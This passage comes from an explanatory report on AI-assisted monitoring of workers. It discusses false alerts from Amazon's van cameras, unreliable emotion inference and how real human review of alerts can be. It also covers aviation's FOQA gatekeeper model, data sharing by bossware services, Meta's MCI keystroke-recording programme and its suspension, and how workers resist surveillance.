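Real van cameras must flag far fewer moments than in this example, or no company would have met Amazon's limit of five events per 100 trips. The true share of false alerts could be much lower than 91%, but Amazon did not give Vice or Royle the figure. The example also assumes that errors fall on drivers at random, and many do not. A driver whose route includes a stop sign behind a bush will get the same false event every day, and averaging over a month will not remove it.

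The harm from a false alert also depends on how the alert is used. A needless drowsiness alarm briefly irritates the driver, while failing to detect a sleepy driver could be fatal, so the alarm's maker should set the threshold low and accept many false alarms. A record that affects pay needs a much higher threshold. A monitoring assistant that uses one threshold for both will either miss sleepy drivers or penalise alert ones.

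### Inferring emotion from faces and voices

Someone who watches a clip from a van can see whether the driver was holding a phone, but no recording can show for certain whether a call-centre agent felt bored or a cashier felt friendly. There is often nothing to check the software's judgement of a feeling against.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of the evidence on faces, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough for anyone to read the emotion from the face. On average, people scowled less than a third of the time when they were angry, and they also scowled for other reasons, such as concentration. How people express a feeling also varied between cultures and situations.

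The base-rate problem makes this worse. If an agent is angry on one call in a hundred, and scowls on 30% of the angry calls and 5% of the others, then the agent is not angry on about 94% of the calls with a scowl.

Voices may carry somewhat more information. Patrik Juslin and Petri Laukka reviewed 104 studies of vocal expression in 2003 and found that listeners could identify emotions well above chance. But most of those studies used actors, and an actor portraying sadness does not sound like a tired agent six hours into a shift.

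Software misreads some workers more than others. In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran the official photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial programs, and one rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled equally. A 2016 study by Rebecca Brewer and colleagues found that autistic people's expressions are harder for others to recognise, and software trained on human labels will probably have the same difficulty. Parkinson's disease can flatten both the face and the voice. Burger King's Patty counts polite words, which also depends on recognising them correctly. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that speech recognition from five large companies got 35% of Black speakers' words wrong, against 19% for white speakers. Speech software has improved a great deal since then, so the gap may now be much smaller, but an employer that scores staff by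 their words should first measure it on its own staff.

Tung, Sonn and colleagues (2025) report that employers use such tools in call centres, banks, nursing and care work. In *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers*, published by the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers, they call many of the tools inaccurate and potentially biased, and doubt that they are fit for disciplining workers.

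An employer could answer that it cares only how the cashier comes across to customers, not what the cashier feels. That is a more modest aim, and software might one day do this well. But the software would have to predict customers' reactions, including their prejudices, so even an accurate tool would give a low score to a worker whom customers wrongly find cold. The EU has banned most emotion inference at work.

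### Who answers for the software's decision

A worker who wants to challenge a score usually has to take it to a supervisor, who may have had no part in producing it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) studied people in that position in *From Tool to Agent*. They interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management at their workplaces, for about 90 minutes each, and watched them use the AI systems in their jobs.

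The systems played three roles. For doctors, the software was an assistant that might flag a possible bleed on a scan, while the doctor made the final decision. For bank staff, it was an arbiter that approved or refused a loan, and the banker had to explain the result to the customer, often without knowing the reason. For the third group, which ranged from restaurant crew to a recruiting director, it was a manager, assigning the work or setting a default that people had to justify not following.

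Lee and colleagues found that workers were still held accountable for decisions the software now made. One banker said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Other bankers recalled people whose bankruptcy followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster. They thought these causes should have counted, but the system gave them little way to record them. The recruiting director could overrule the software's recommendation, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

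A delivery company's manager who phones a driver about a flagged clip is much like the banker, because Amazon sets the threshold. The study did not cover that case directly, since most of its interviewees used AI to judge customers, patients or applicants and were not under review themselves. The interviewees in each role also came almost entirely from one line of work, so some differences between the roles may be differences between hospitals, banks and restaurants.

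One of its findings does apply to monitored workers. A crew member at a restaurant chain wondered why the software always put the same colleague at the bar, and whether speed was the reason. An explanation of a single shift would not have answered that. Workers may need to see the pattern across many decisions, which an appeal about one event does not show them.

### What makes human review real

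In human review, a person examines the machine's conclusion and the evidence for it before the conclusion affects the worker, and can overrule it. Companies often say they have human review. Uber, whose ride-hailing app finds passengers for drivers and monitors the drivers, told a Dutch court that a team in Kraków manually investigated each signal of possible fraud before Uber dismissed a driver. Turner (2023), a barrister, reports that in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no example of the team contacting a driver after the first warning and temporary block.

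The court also ordered Uber to tell drivers which factors had counted against them. When Uber failed to do so for two of them, a lower court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an account by ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the case.

Both the reviewer and the worker need the recording. Without it, the reviewer can only confirm that the software produced the alert, and the worker has to argue from memory about a few seconds of driving days earlier. Amazon's warehouses offer a better model in one respect, because managers there act as what Cheon and Erickson call "context probers", looking for the circumstances behind a worker's numbers.

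Time is just as important. At one minute per clip, the 1,094 alerts in the example above would take about 18 hours to review. A reviewer with two hours will skim, and people who skim tend to accept what is on the screen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

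Studies differ widely on how often reviewers accept the machine's answer. *BiasLab* (2026) found that people who got hiring recommendations from a racially biased AI picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, though they chose equally between groups without AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, cites research in which judges followed a risk score's recommendation 70% of the time, and other studies in which people often overrode the software. These rates are hard to interpret alone, because a judge who agrees with the score may have reached the same view without it.

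Expertise seems to help reviewers avoid relying too much on AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found people relying too much on AI and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online recruits with no stake in the answer. A former driver who reviews van clips with care may therefore be more likely to catch the assistant's mistakes than a contractor paid by the clip.

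The reviewer must also be able to overrule the software without being penalized. Amazon's delivery companies could watch the clips but could not change the score. A reviewer who must justify every disagreement with the software, but no agreement, will learn to agree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for reasons in both cases, having the reviewer judge the case before seeing the machine's answer, and auditing a sample of the agreements. Based on its reading of the EU's AI Act, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests also checking whether more than one person looks at each case. Lawmakers in California have turned to human review too.

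An employer can check its reviewers by slipping clips with known false alerts into the queue and counting how many they catch. The overall rate of overturned alerts is a poorer guide because it also depends on the camera's accuracy. In the example, an honest reviewer would overturn ten of eleven alerts, but the same reviewer would overturn very few if the camera were far more accurate.

### Human supervisors make mistakes too

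Employers can fairly reply that supervisors misjudged workers long before there were cameras. A supervisor who decides from across the room that someone is slacking may be tired, biased or looking at the wrong person, and leaves no record to contest. Video can also clear a driver, for instance by showing that another car caused the crash. Human review can also make a decision worse. *Man and machine* cites an experiment in which people with an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

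This is a good argument against going back to unrecorded judgments, and it strengthens the case for giving workers the recording. A clip that only the employer can open protects the driver no better than a supervisor's memory. The software also has thousands of chances a day to be wrong about a driver, far more than a supervisor who rides along twice a year. A badly chosen threshold repeats the same mistake in every van, though changing that one setting would fix the whole fleet if someone with access to it hears about the problem.

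Most of the appeals described here wrongly leave it to the worker to get an alert removed, so every false alert that nobody contests stays on the record. If drivers contested one in ten of the 999 false alerts in the example and won every time, about 900 would remain. An employer could instead count an alert only after a person had watched the clip and the driver had been given a chance to respond. Reviewing the clips would take the employer 18 hours for every 1,094 alerts, which would give it a strong reason to buy a camera that raised fewer false ones.

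## Could the assistant help workers without reporting on them?

Drivers have to contest false alerts only because the camera sends them to someone else. Warning the driver takes a camera, a processor and a loudspeaker, which all fit in the van. An employer that wanted to warn drivers without reporting on them could limit what data leaves the van, how long anyone keeps it, how much detail managers see, who controls it, or what managers may do with it.

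### Keeping the recording in the van

The simplest limit is to process the recording on the device and send nothing out. A camera that uses its own processor to detect closed eyes can sound an alarm without any video leaving the van, so no manager, vendor or hacker can get the video later. But processing on the device does not prevent reporting by itself. Amazon's van cameras detected events on the device and then uploaded the clips. A camera could also keep all its video and still send the words "distracted, 10:42", which is enough to affect a driver's pay. Drivers cannot tell what a camera sends by looking at it, so someone has to intercept its transmissions to find out.

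Deleting the recording straight after the alert prevents anyone from using it later for other purposes, but the clip may be the only thing that can clear the driver. Deleting the video while keeping the score is worse than keeping both, because it leaves the driver with an accusation and no evidence. An employer that deletes the recording should therefore delete the score at the same time. Alternatively, the device could hold the clip for a few days, let the driver save it, and then record over it.

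### How a group total can identify one person

Employers can also show managers only group totals, as Burger King says it does with its politeness count. This works for large groups but not small ones. Suppose a restaurant's software reports the share of each shift's orders in which staff said the approved phrases, without naming anyone. Each cashier takes 100 orders a shift and behaves about the same every shift.

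| Shift | At the window | Score the manager sees | What the manager can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | Ana | 60% | Ana scores 60% |
| Monday evening | Ana and Ben | 75% | Ben scores 90% |
| Tuesday morning | Ana, Ben and Cara | 70% | Cara scores 60% |

The first score is Ana's alone. The manager can use it to work out Ben's from the second, because 60 and 90 average 75, and then Cara's from the third. Besides the scores, the manager needs only the rota. Real scores would vary from day to day, so the estimates would be rough at first, but they would improve with every week of data.

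A minimum group size does not keep individual scores private if the manager can ask for more than one total. Suppose the software does not report on fewer than five people. Six cashiers together score 80%, and five of them score 84%. If each took 100 orders, the six said the phrases in 480 orders and the five in 420, so the sixth cashier said them in 60 out of 100.

Another remedy is to add a random error to each total, large enough to hide any one person's effect on it. Statisticians call the formal version differential privacy. In a group of three, one person can move the average by up to 33 points, so an error big enough to hide that person would make the score useless. In a group of 300, one person can move it by only a third of a point, so a tiny error is enough. A chain could therefore learn whether its staff across a whole region greet customers without learning whether Ana does. But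 the method could not give a manager a useful score for last night's shift if only two or three people worked it.

### Control by the worker, and promises not to punish

If workers controlled their own records, a driver could use a clip to contest an alert and otherwise keep it private. But unless employers are barred from both asking for the records and rewarding people who hand them over, workers with good records could start sharing them, and anyone who kept a record private could soon look suspicious.

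The remaining option is to leave the data where they are and forbid managers to use them for discipline. This limit is the easiest to evade, since a manager who has seen a clip can find another reason to cut someone's shifts. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta said it would not use the data it records on employees' computers in performance reviews. But a company can withdraw such a promise whenever it likes, so a rule is binding only if someone outside management can enforce it.

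### How airlines analyse flights without naming pilots

Airlines have combined several of these limits for decades. Their Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) programmes analyse data from ordinary flights to find risks before they cause an accident. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a trial with airlines in 1995, and running a programme is voluntary.

The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), its guidance for airlines, explains the process. A recorder on the aircraft stores measurements such as speed and bank angle, sometimes more than 2,000 kinds. Software on the ground flags every event that crosses a limit the airline has set, such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet a minute on approach. A team that includes representatives of the pilots and the airline then discards false flags. For example, an aircraft that sidesteps to a parallel runway will appear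 to have drifted off course. This is much like the false flag a delivery driver gets when a car cuts in front of the van, except that here people who know the job review the event before it counts.

Early in the processing, the software hides anything that could identify the crew. The FAA calls data "de-identified" only if nobody could use them to trace a particular flight, date or crew. For a limited period, one person, the gatekeeper, can still link the data to the crew. The gatekeeper is typically a working captain chosen by the pilots' union. Nobody may question a pilot about a flagged flight unless the gatekeeper agrees, and the gatekeeper is normally the one who contacts the pilot.

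The union's role makes it easier for pilots to speak freely, and the calls are useful because the data can mislead. *Flight Safety and Monitoring Programs*, by the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union, gives the example of a crew that descended unusually fast because air traffic control cleared them to. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, publishes a template agreement that also puts a gatekeeper between managers and crew.

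In return, the pilots' union agrees that the airline may record and analyse their flights, and it supplies pilots to help run the programme. The airline agrees to limit who sees the data and how they are used. In one agreement in Law Insider's *FOQA PROGRAM Sample Clauses*, neither side can change the programme without the other's consent, and the aim is the "ultimate anonymity" of crew members. The same protections apply to data from flight simulators. Where pilots have no union, the FAA's guidance calls for a written company policy that protects them from discipline based on the data.

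### What the regulator may not do

The FAA, as well as airlines, could have punished pilots over the data, since it can fine them and suspend their licences. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 13.401, removed most of that threat in November 2001. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) contains the rule and the FAA's reasons for it. The agency may not use FOQA data in enforcement action against an airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. The airline must first get the FAA's approval for a plan that covers how it will collect the data, fix the problems they reveal, and give the FAA group totals.

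Airlines and pilots won this protection because they could refuse to take part. Both had endorsed the programmes, but they told the FAA that they would not continue without a binding rule. In April 2000 Congress ordered the agency to write one. The FAA's first draft would have barred punitive enforcement but still allowed what it called remedial enforcement. Most commenters objected strongly, and the FAA dropped the allowance for remedial enforcement.

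The protection does not cover evidence from other sources. If the totals point to a problem, the FAA can send inspectors and act on what they see. It can also withdraw approval from an airline that fails to fix a danger that its data reveal. The rule does not stop an airline from disciplining its own pilots, which is why the union agreement or company policy is essential. AVweb's *FOQA* also lists the worry that the data could come out in civil lawsuits.

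About twelve airlines had monitoring programmes when the rule came out. By 2026, according to the FAA's *Supporting Statement A*, 57 operators had one and four more were waiting for approval. Better recorders probably explain some of that growth. The union ALPA, which represents more than 80,000 pilots, still supports the programme. The union's aviation safety chair, Jangelis (2026), wrote to the FAA that the approved plan helps build pilots' trust. A union would be unlikely to keep supporting routine monitoring of its members if airlines often used it against them.

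There is some evidence that pilots respond to group results. In *Pilots*, a report for The Seattle Times, Gates quotes a senior Alaska Airlines captain on one example. After a 2002 FAA directive about the Boeing 737, Alaska told its pilots not to raise the spoilers, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft, above 270 knots. The next month's data showed 45 breaches, most lasting seconds. The airline posted that figure for its pilots, and the following month there was one breach. This is one captain's recollection, and some pilots may have needed a month to get used to the new limit. But the aircraft recorded the breaches directly, so the figures do not depend on software guessing what a pilot was paying attention to.

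These protections can also fail. In July 2019 the union at Horizon Air, Alaska's sister airline, complained to the parent company's board about a safety event the previous summer. It alleged that managers had improperly used protected data against the pilots involved, and that the whole FOQA team, including the company's own representatives, had resigned in response. The company denied misusing the data and said it had not known who the crew were. Gates does not settle who was right. If the union's account is accurate, the written limits did not stop the managers, but the team could at least see the breach and resign.

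### What van drivers and restaurant staff lack

| What protects pilots | Amazon's delivery drivers | Burger King's staff |
|---|---|---|
| A union pilot controls access to names | Amazon and the delivery company can both open a driver's clips | The manager knows who was on shift |
| A union agreement or company policy limits discipline | Camera events lower drivers' weekly ratings | The company says it does not score individuals |
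| The FAA approves the plan and can withdraw approval | No regulator approves the scoring | No regulator approves the scoring |
| Airlines and pilots could hold out for better terms | Drivers who refused the cameras lost their jobs | Staff need the headset to take orders |

The last row probably matters most. The FAA could get the data it wanted only if airlines and pilots cooperated, and airlines cannot quickly replace their pilots. Amazon already has its drivers' data and can usually replace a driver far more easily.

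Hiding a worker's identity would also be harder in a van. Flight data describe the aircraft, while a clip from a van camera often shows the driver's face, so removing the name is not enough. Many of Amazon's contractors are small, and the owner of a firm with 20 drivers could recognise one from the route and the time of day. A gatekeeper for van drivers would therefore have to cover many contractors and decide which clips anyone else could see. Amazon controls the scoring system, so it could set this up without a union or a new law. Drivers across a region could elect the gatekeeper, but nobody could stop Amazon from abolishing the post.

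### The objection about one dangerous driver

Employers can object that group totals will never stop one dangerous driver. If one driver in a fleet of 200 texts at the wheel, the fleet's average will barely move, and that driver may kill somebody. John Hornibrook, Horizon's vice-president of flight operations, raised a similar worry in a memo to senior pilots, where he listed incidents he thought were unsafe and warned that doing nothing would end in an accident.

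The aviation programme can deal with individual crews because its data are not anonymous to everyone. The gatekeeper can identify the crew and talk to them, and Gates reports that pilots can lose their jobs if an incident is serious enough. A van fleet could work similarly. The gatekeeper might speak to a driver after the first confirmed clip of texting, arrange coaching after the second, and give the employer the driver's name after the third.

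An employer that gives up individual scores also loses less than it might expect, because false alerts can make the scores a poor guide to who drives badly. A clip that a person has watched is much better evidence, and a gatekeeper can pass it to the employer.

These replies don't fully answer the objection. Gatekeepers may be too lenient with colleagues they like. Airlines can also find poor pilots in other ways, because most airliners carry two pilots and crews take regular simulator tests, whereas a van driver works alone. The case for letting employers identify workers is therefore stronger for van drivers than for pilots. A sensible rule would list a few dangerous acts, such as texting or driving without a seatbelt, and let the employer see names only for those, after someone had watched the clip. It would not let the employer use the same clips to ask about slow deliveries. The objection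 has almost no force in restaurants, because a cashier who forgets to say "please" doesn't endanger anyone.

### Where nine monitoring services sent workers' data

Gatekeepers and union agreements restrain the employer, but the software's maker usually holds the data too. In *Workplace Monitoring Platforms Are Sharing Your Data* (Kaplan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a team led by Stephanie Nguyen, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, tested what happens when nobody limits where the data go. The nine services were Apploye, Buddy Punch, Deputy, Desklog, Hubstaff, Monitask, Time Doctor 2, VeriClock and When I Work. These are mostly time clocks and activity trackers, so not all are monitoring assistants.

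The researchers signed up for each service as an employer, created a worker's account and logged in as that worker, according to Northeastern Global News' *Workers’ information shared with third-party companies, new research reveals* (2026). As they did so, they used HTTP Toolkit, a program that intercepts the traffic between an app and the internet, to see what each service sent and to whom. The same method could be used to check a vendor's claim that a camera or headset does not send its recordings elsewhere.

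All nine services sent identifying details, such as names, email addresses and employers, to outside companies. Kaplan and colleagues counted 121 cases. The recipients included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the mobile advertising company AppLovin. Some services also sent email addresses to ZoomInfo, which sells data about businesses and their employees. An email address is valuable because data brokers can match it to a person's home address and phone number. Managers' accounts produced 76 of the 121 cases.

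The services also sent information about online activity, such as internet addresses, device details and pages visited, to 145 outside domains, including one belonging to the Russian search company Yandex. Each service contacted between 14 and 54 of these domains. Three of the nine services could track a worker's precise location while the app ran in the background, and three could require access to the phone's motion sensors before a worker clocked in.

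The 145 domains belong to fewer than 145 companies, since Google owns at least two of them. Some recipients have an ordinary business role, such as Stripe, which processes payments. The researchers also did not report that any service had sent screenshots, keystrokes or productivity scores to advertisers. They warned that such data could feed a hidden market in workers' reputations, but they did not observe this happening.

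The companies' replies were partly about this distinction. Time Doctor answered the researchers with a message from a chatbot. Its spokesperson later told Feiner (2026, *Meta and Google get data from the app your boss uses*) that the company shares no activity records, screenshots or web usage with advertisers or data brokers, and that the recipients in the study were documented contractors or standard marketing tools. Deputy's chief technology officer, Ciaran Hale, said that the researchers seemed to have confused marketing cookies on its public website with its secure app for employees. Nguyen replied that they had followed a worker's whole path from the website's login button, and that the application sent out names, emails and company names whenever anyone used it. The company When I Work asked the researchers to send the findings again, and Hubstaff said it would get back to them. Those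 two companies and the other five did not immediately answer Feiner.

Hale's explanation may account for some of the sharing. Kaplan and colleagues found 104 cases when people used the services through a web browser and 39 through mobile apps, as one would expect if marketing tools on websites were responsible for many of them. But those tools cannot explain the 39 cases in the apps. It also doesn't help workers much that their names and email addresses were shared through a marketing tool, because they had to use that login page to do their jobs.

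Workers could not have learned most of this from the companies' privacy policies or terms of service. Only Hubstaff and Time Doctor named the outside companies that received data, and both lists left out some that the researchers found. *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data*, published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argues that lawmakers should stop relying on notice and consent and ban the sale or sharing of workers' data outright. Until then, employers are better placed than workers to prevent the sharing, because they choose the software and can write limits into the contract. A worker who objects to a time clock's data sharing can only refuse to log in, and may then not get paid.

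## What can workers without a union do when monitoring is compulsory?

Airline pilots could set terms for how employers used their flight data because they had a union to bargain for them. Meta's office staff in the United States had no union when the company began recording their computer use in April 2026. The recording had stopped two months later, but it is unclear how much the staff had to do with that.

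### What Meta recorded and why

The software, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites and took occasional screenshots, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), which drew on internal memos. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that the software covered hundreds of sites, including Google, LinkedIn, GitHub and Slack. It also covered Gmail. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told worried staff that it might be best not to check personal email on a work computer.

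Meta wanted the recordings to train AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Its models were good at coding but struggled with simple things like choosing from a dropdown menu. The usual remedy is to train a model on screenshots, each paired with what the person did next. After enough of these pairs, the model can predict the correct click on a new screen.

Meta's MCI was not a monitoring assistant, because it did not help anyone with a task. Training the models was not a secondary use either, since Meta announced that purpose at the start. The developer that trained a customer-support assistant on agents' old chats came closer to a secondary use, because the agents had written those chats only to help customers.

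OnLabor, a labour-law blog, describes such unpaid training of automation as hidden wage theft. That seems too strong, because Meta paid its staff for the hours it recorded, and employers usually own what their staff produce. But the blog has a point, because the pay was for the staff's regular jobs. An employee who is asked to write a manual for a successor knows what it is for and can ask for something in return. With MCI, Meta could get much the same knowledge as a by-product of ordinary work and keep using it after the employee left.

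Meta staff asked Bosworth whether they could decline the monitoring. "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," he replied, according to Platformer. Carolan (2026) explains in *Meta’s Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* that Meta left out its European staff because EU privacy law does not permit such monitoring. American employees who objected could therefore point to colleagues who did their jobs without being monitored in this way.

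Meta promised to keep the data out of performance reviews. More broadly, a spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the company would use the data only to train models. He also said that safeguards protected sensitive content, but did not explain what the safeguards excluded.

Many employees worried more about losing their jobs than about their performance reviews. Bosworth had written that he wanted agents to "primarily do the work" while people directed and reviewed them. In the week of the launch, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. Agents trained on the recordings cannot have replaced anyone in that round, which was due to start on 20 May, four weeks after the launch. But Reuters reported that Meta was considering more large cuts later in the year, and by then the agents might have learned from the recordings.

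### The petition and the 30-minute pause

On 12 May, Meta employees at several US offices found flyers in meeting rooms, in toilets and beside vending machines. The flyers called Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and asked staff to sign an online petition, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). Both the flyers and the petition cited the federal law that protects workers who organise to improve their conditions. In Britain, where MCI did not run, a group of Meta employees began a union drive with United Tech and Allied Workers, News Times' *Meta faces pushback over tracking employee clicks and keystrokes for AI training* (2026) reported.

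In *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, the petitioners asked Meta to stop collecting such data for AI training from anyone, including contract workers and interns. They objected that nobody had consented and that the recordings would inevitably capture health information and other personal data. They also warned of breaches, citing the €91 million fine that Irish regulators imposed on Meta in 2024 for storing users' passwords unprotected. They alleged, without giving evidence, that executives had been able to opt out.

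Many people signed with their full names and job titles, which was risky just before a mass layoff. They included software engineers, a product designer and a data-centre engineer. An engineer who protested separately on an internal forum wrote that layoffs and budget cuts had already produced "a growing sense of dread", Futurism reported.

By early June the petition had more than 1,500 signatures, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. That was roughly 2% of Meta's workforce of about 80,000. The share among US staff, the only ones Meta was recording, would have been higher.

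Others resisted without signing anything, by disabling the software or ignoring the pop-ups that asked for permission, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta scales back its employee tracking tool after staff backlash* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. Bosworth's rule allowed no opt-out, but the software evidently relied on employees to click a button.

Meta made some concessions on 2 June. Stephane Kasriel, a vice-president in its AI division, told staff that they could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions, as Paul (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*. His team had also reduced the drain on laptop batteries, after complaints that MCI's data use was causing home internet usage to spike. Exemptions were open to remote staff with bandwidth or charging problems and to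 people who handled sensitive material, according to DIGIT, but apparently not to staff who simply disliked the programme.

A pause button helps an employee who knows that something private is coming, such as booking a medical appointment. It helps much less when a colleague sends an unexpected message about a divorce. Recording also stayed on by default, so Meta recorded anyone who forgot to press the button. The petitioners still demanded that Meta scrap MCI "entirely, immediately, forever".

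### The data leak and the suspension

On 22 June a Meta engineer issued an internal security notice warning that anyone in the company could access data from MCI. The notice covered 45,000 database tables, which included private conversations, transcriptions and data on people's performance, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. One employee said that personal tax and medical records were there too, Quartz (2026) reported. The data was exposed because Meta had set the access permissions wrongly, not because an outsider had broken in, as The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) explains. eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* reports that Meta's first fix did not hold.

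The petition was not the only warning. In May, reports had described MCI as collecting more than Meta had disclosed and storing it unencrypted, according to TechNadu's *Meta Pauses Model Capability Initiative (MCI) Over Data Security Concerns*. When staff asked in April what kind of privacy review the project had passed, Bosworth had answered, "the usual kind?" He now conceded that the programme had not met that review's standards.

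Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly looked at the data, and suspended MCI the same day. It told a reporter before it told its own staff, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported in mid-September, two months later, that the programme was still suspended. By then more than 1,800 people had signed the petition. Meta had not cancelled MCI, but indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed.

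The company has not explained how it used the recordings or whether it trained any models on them. This matters because workers should be able to withdraw consent. An employee who declines a future version of MCI will stop new recordings, but even deleting the old ones would not remove what a model had already learned from them.

The leak also weakened Stone's assurance about performance reviews. While the tables were open, any manager could have read a subordinate's private conversations, and the staff could not check whether any had.

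In July, 26 employees sued Meta over the layoffs. They allege that Meta chose whom to dismiss partly from keystroke and activity data and dashboards showing how much each person used AI (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). All 26 had taken medical, parental or other protected leave, and they argue that people on leave cannot build up activity or AI-use scores. Meta says that the claims lack merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions.

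No court has tested these allegations. If the keystroke data came from MCI, Meta broke its promise. But MCI had run for only about four weeks when the layoffs were due to begin, and a company like Meta has other logs of what its staff do. The employees may learn which records Meta used if the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents.

### What moved Meta?

The staff's protest probably won the pause button. Kasriel's memo came three weeks after the flyers and mentioned the staff's concerns about personal data and their wish for more control. The complaints about batteries and internet use may have helped as much as the petition, since they were hard to dismiss as political.

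The leak is the best explanation for the suspension, because Meta acted on the day of the security notice and gave the leak as its reason. It is a poorer explanation for what followed, because correcting access permissions should not take two months and better security would not require Meta to make the programme optional. The promise to make it optional answers the petitioners' complaint about consent. But that promise was easy to make while the programme was not running, and Meta may have collected enough data or found it less useful than it hoped.

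Publicity must have made things harder for Meta. Employees passed memos, screenshots and a recording of a meeting to reporters, so each internal dispute became news within days. But Meta had faced bad press about privacy for years without abandoning its plans, so publicity alone seems an unlikely cause.

The staff's skills may have given them some leverage. In the leaked recording, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that AI models "learn from watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's employees were more intelligent on average than the contractors it could hire to produce such data. A company that wants data from a particular group has a reason to keep its members cooperative, particularly if they know how to disable the software. But Meta was dismissing 8,000 of its employees at the time, which suggests it was not very worried about losing them.

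Giving way was also easy for Meta, which could stop MCI without interrupting anyone's work. Amazon, by contrast, uses its van cameras to rate drivers and calculate bonuses, so switching them off would mean changing how it runs its deliveries. The evidence does not show which of these factors mattered most, but workers who copied the petition without a leak, or against a system their employer relied on every day, should expect less success.

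### Resisting alone

Most workers cannot circulate a petition among tens of thousands of colleagues. In *It's Always a Losing Game* (2025), Sum, Shi and Fox studied what people do instead. They found 783 relevant posts about workplace monitoring, written between 2019 and 2022, on nine work-related Reddit forums, and analysed a random sample of 200 along with the comments. They also interviewed ten employees and managers from fields such as customer service, marketing, and food and drink.

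Workers described stress, lower productivity and a greater risk of discipline. They also thought the technology made their managers more suspicious. The table lists the main ways workers resisted, along with two examples from earlier research that Sum and colleagues review.

| Tactic | What workers do | What it can cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Commiseration | Compare experiences with other workers, often anonymously | Little, but the monitoring continues |
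| Obfuscation | Feed the system false activity, as when call-centre agents leave a line open after the customer hangs up | Discipline or dismissal if a manager notices |
| Soldiering | Work slowly on purpose | A poor rating, and possibly the job |
| Keeping their own records | Track their pay to catch discrepancies, as some ride-hailing drivers do | Time and skill, and a ban if it breaks the platform's rules |
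| Quitting | Leave | Their income, until they find other work |

The paper's title comes from a Reddit user who described workplaces that compare each person's speed with the average and discipline anyone slower. Suppose five warehouse pickers handle 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 items an hour, averaging 100. If the two slowest pickers speed up to 100 to protect their jobs, the average rises to 106, which leaves three people below it. When those three reach 106, the average becomes nearly 110. If this continues, everyone ends up close to the pace of the fastest picker, and the slower ones are no safer for working harder.

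Such a target also means that some kinds of resistance hurt colleagues. A worker who fakes activity raises the average that everyone else has to meet, while one who slows down alone falls further below it. If all five pickers slowed by a tenth, though, the average would also fall by a tenth and nobody would look worse against the others. The employer could respond with a fixed target, but it would then have to choose and defend a number.

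The Reddit posts show which tactics people discuss, but not how often those tactics work. Sum and colleagues left out posts that drew fewer comments than typical for their forum, which favours stories that other users found striking. Seventy of the 200 posts came from r/antiwork, whose members are unlikely to be neutral about employers. The researchers also excluded forums for particular companies and occupations, such as those for delivery drivers and nannies.

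Workers can share information without forming a union. Sum and colleagues point to two examples. Turkopticon is a website where people who do small online tasks through Amazon's Mechanical Turk rate the clients who post them. Another tool, a calculator, lets gig workers at the delivery service Shipt pool their pay records and find disparities. Neither tool stops employers from monitoring workers, but newcomers can use Turkopticon to learn which clients to avoid before accepting work, and the calculator gives Shipt workers evidence that none of them could gather alone.

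### Domestic workers and smart home cameras

Nannies and cleaners often have no colleagues to discuss monitoring with. They work in someone else's home, and the camera's owner may also decide whether they keep the job. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 domestic workers in Britain about cameras and voice assistants with AI features. The researchers recruited them through Facebook groups and university mailing lists for interviews averaging about 74 minutes. All of them regularly used or encountered such devices both in an employer's home and in their own.

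Some of these devices fit the definition of a monitoring assistant. A camera that detects crying can alert a nanny in another room and also show the parents how long the nanny took to respond. Speakers may keep a history of voice commands. He and colleagues also describe "orphaned" profiles, records of a worker that may stay in the household's system after the job ends.

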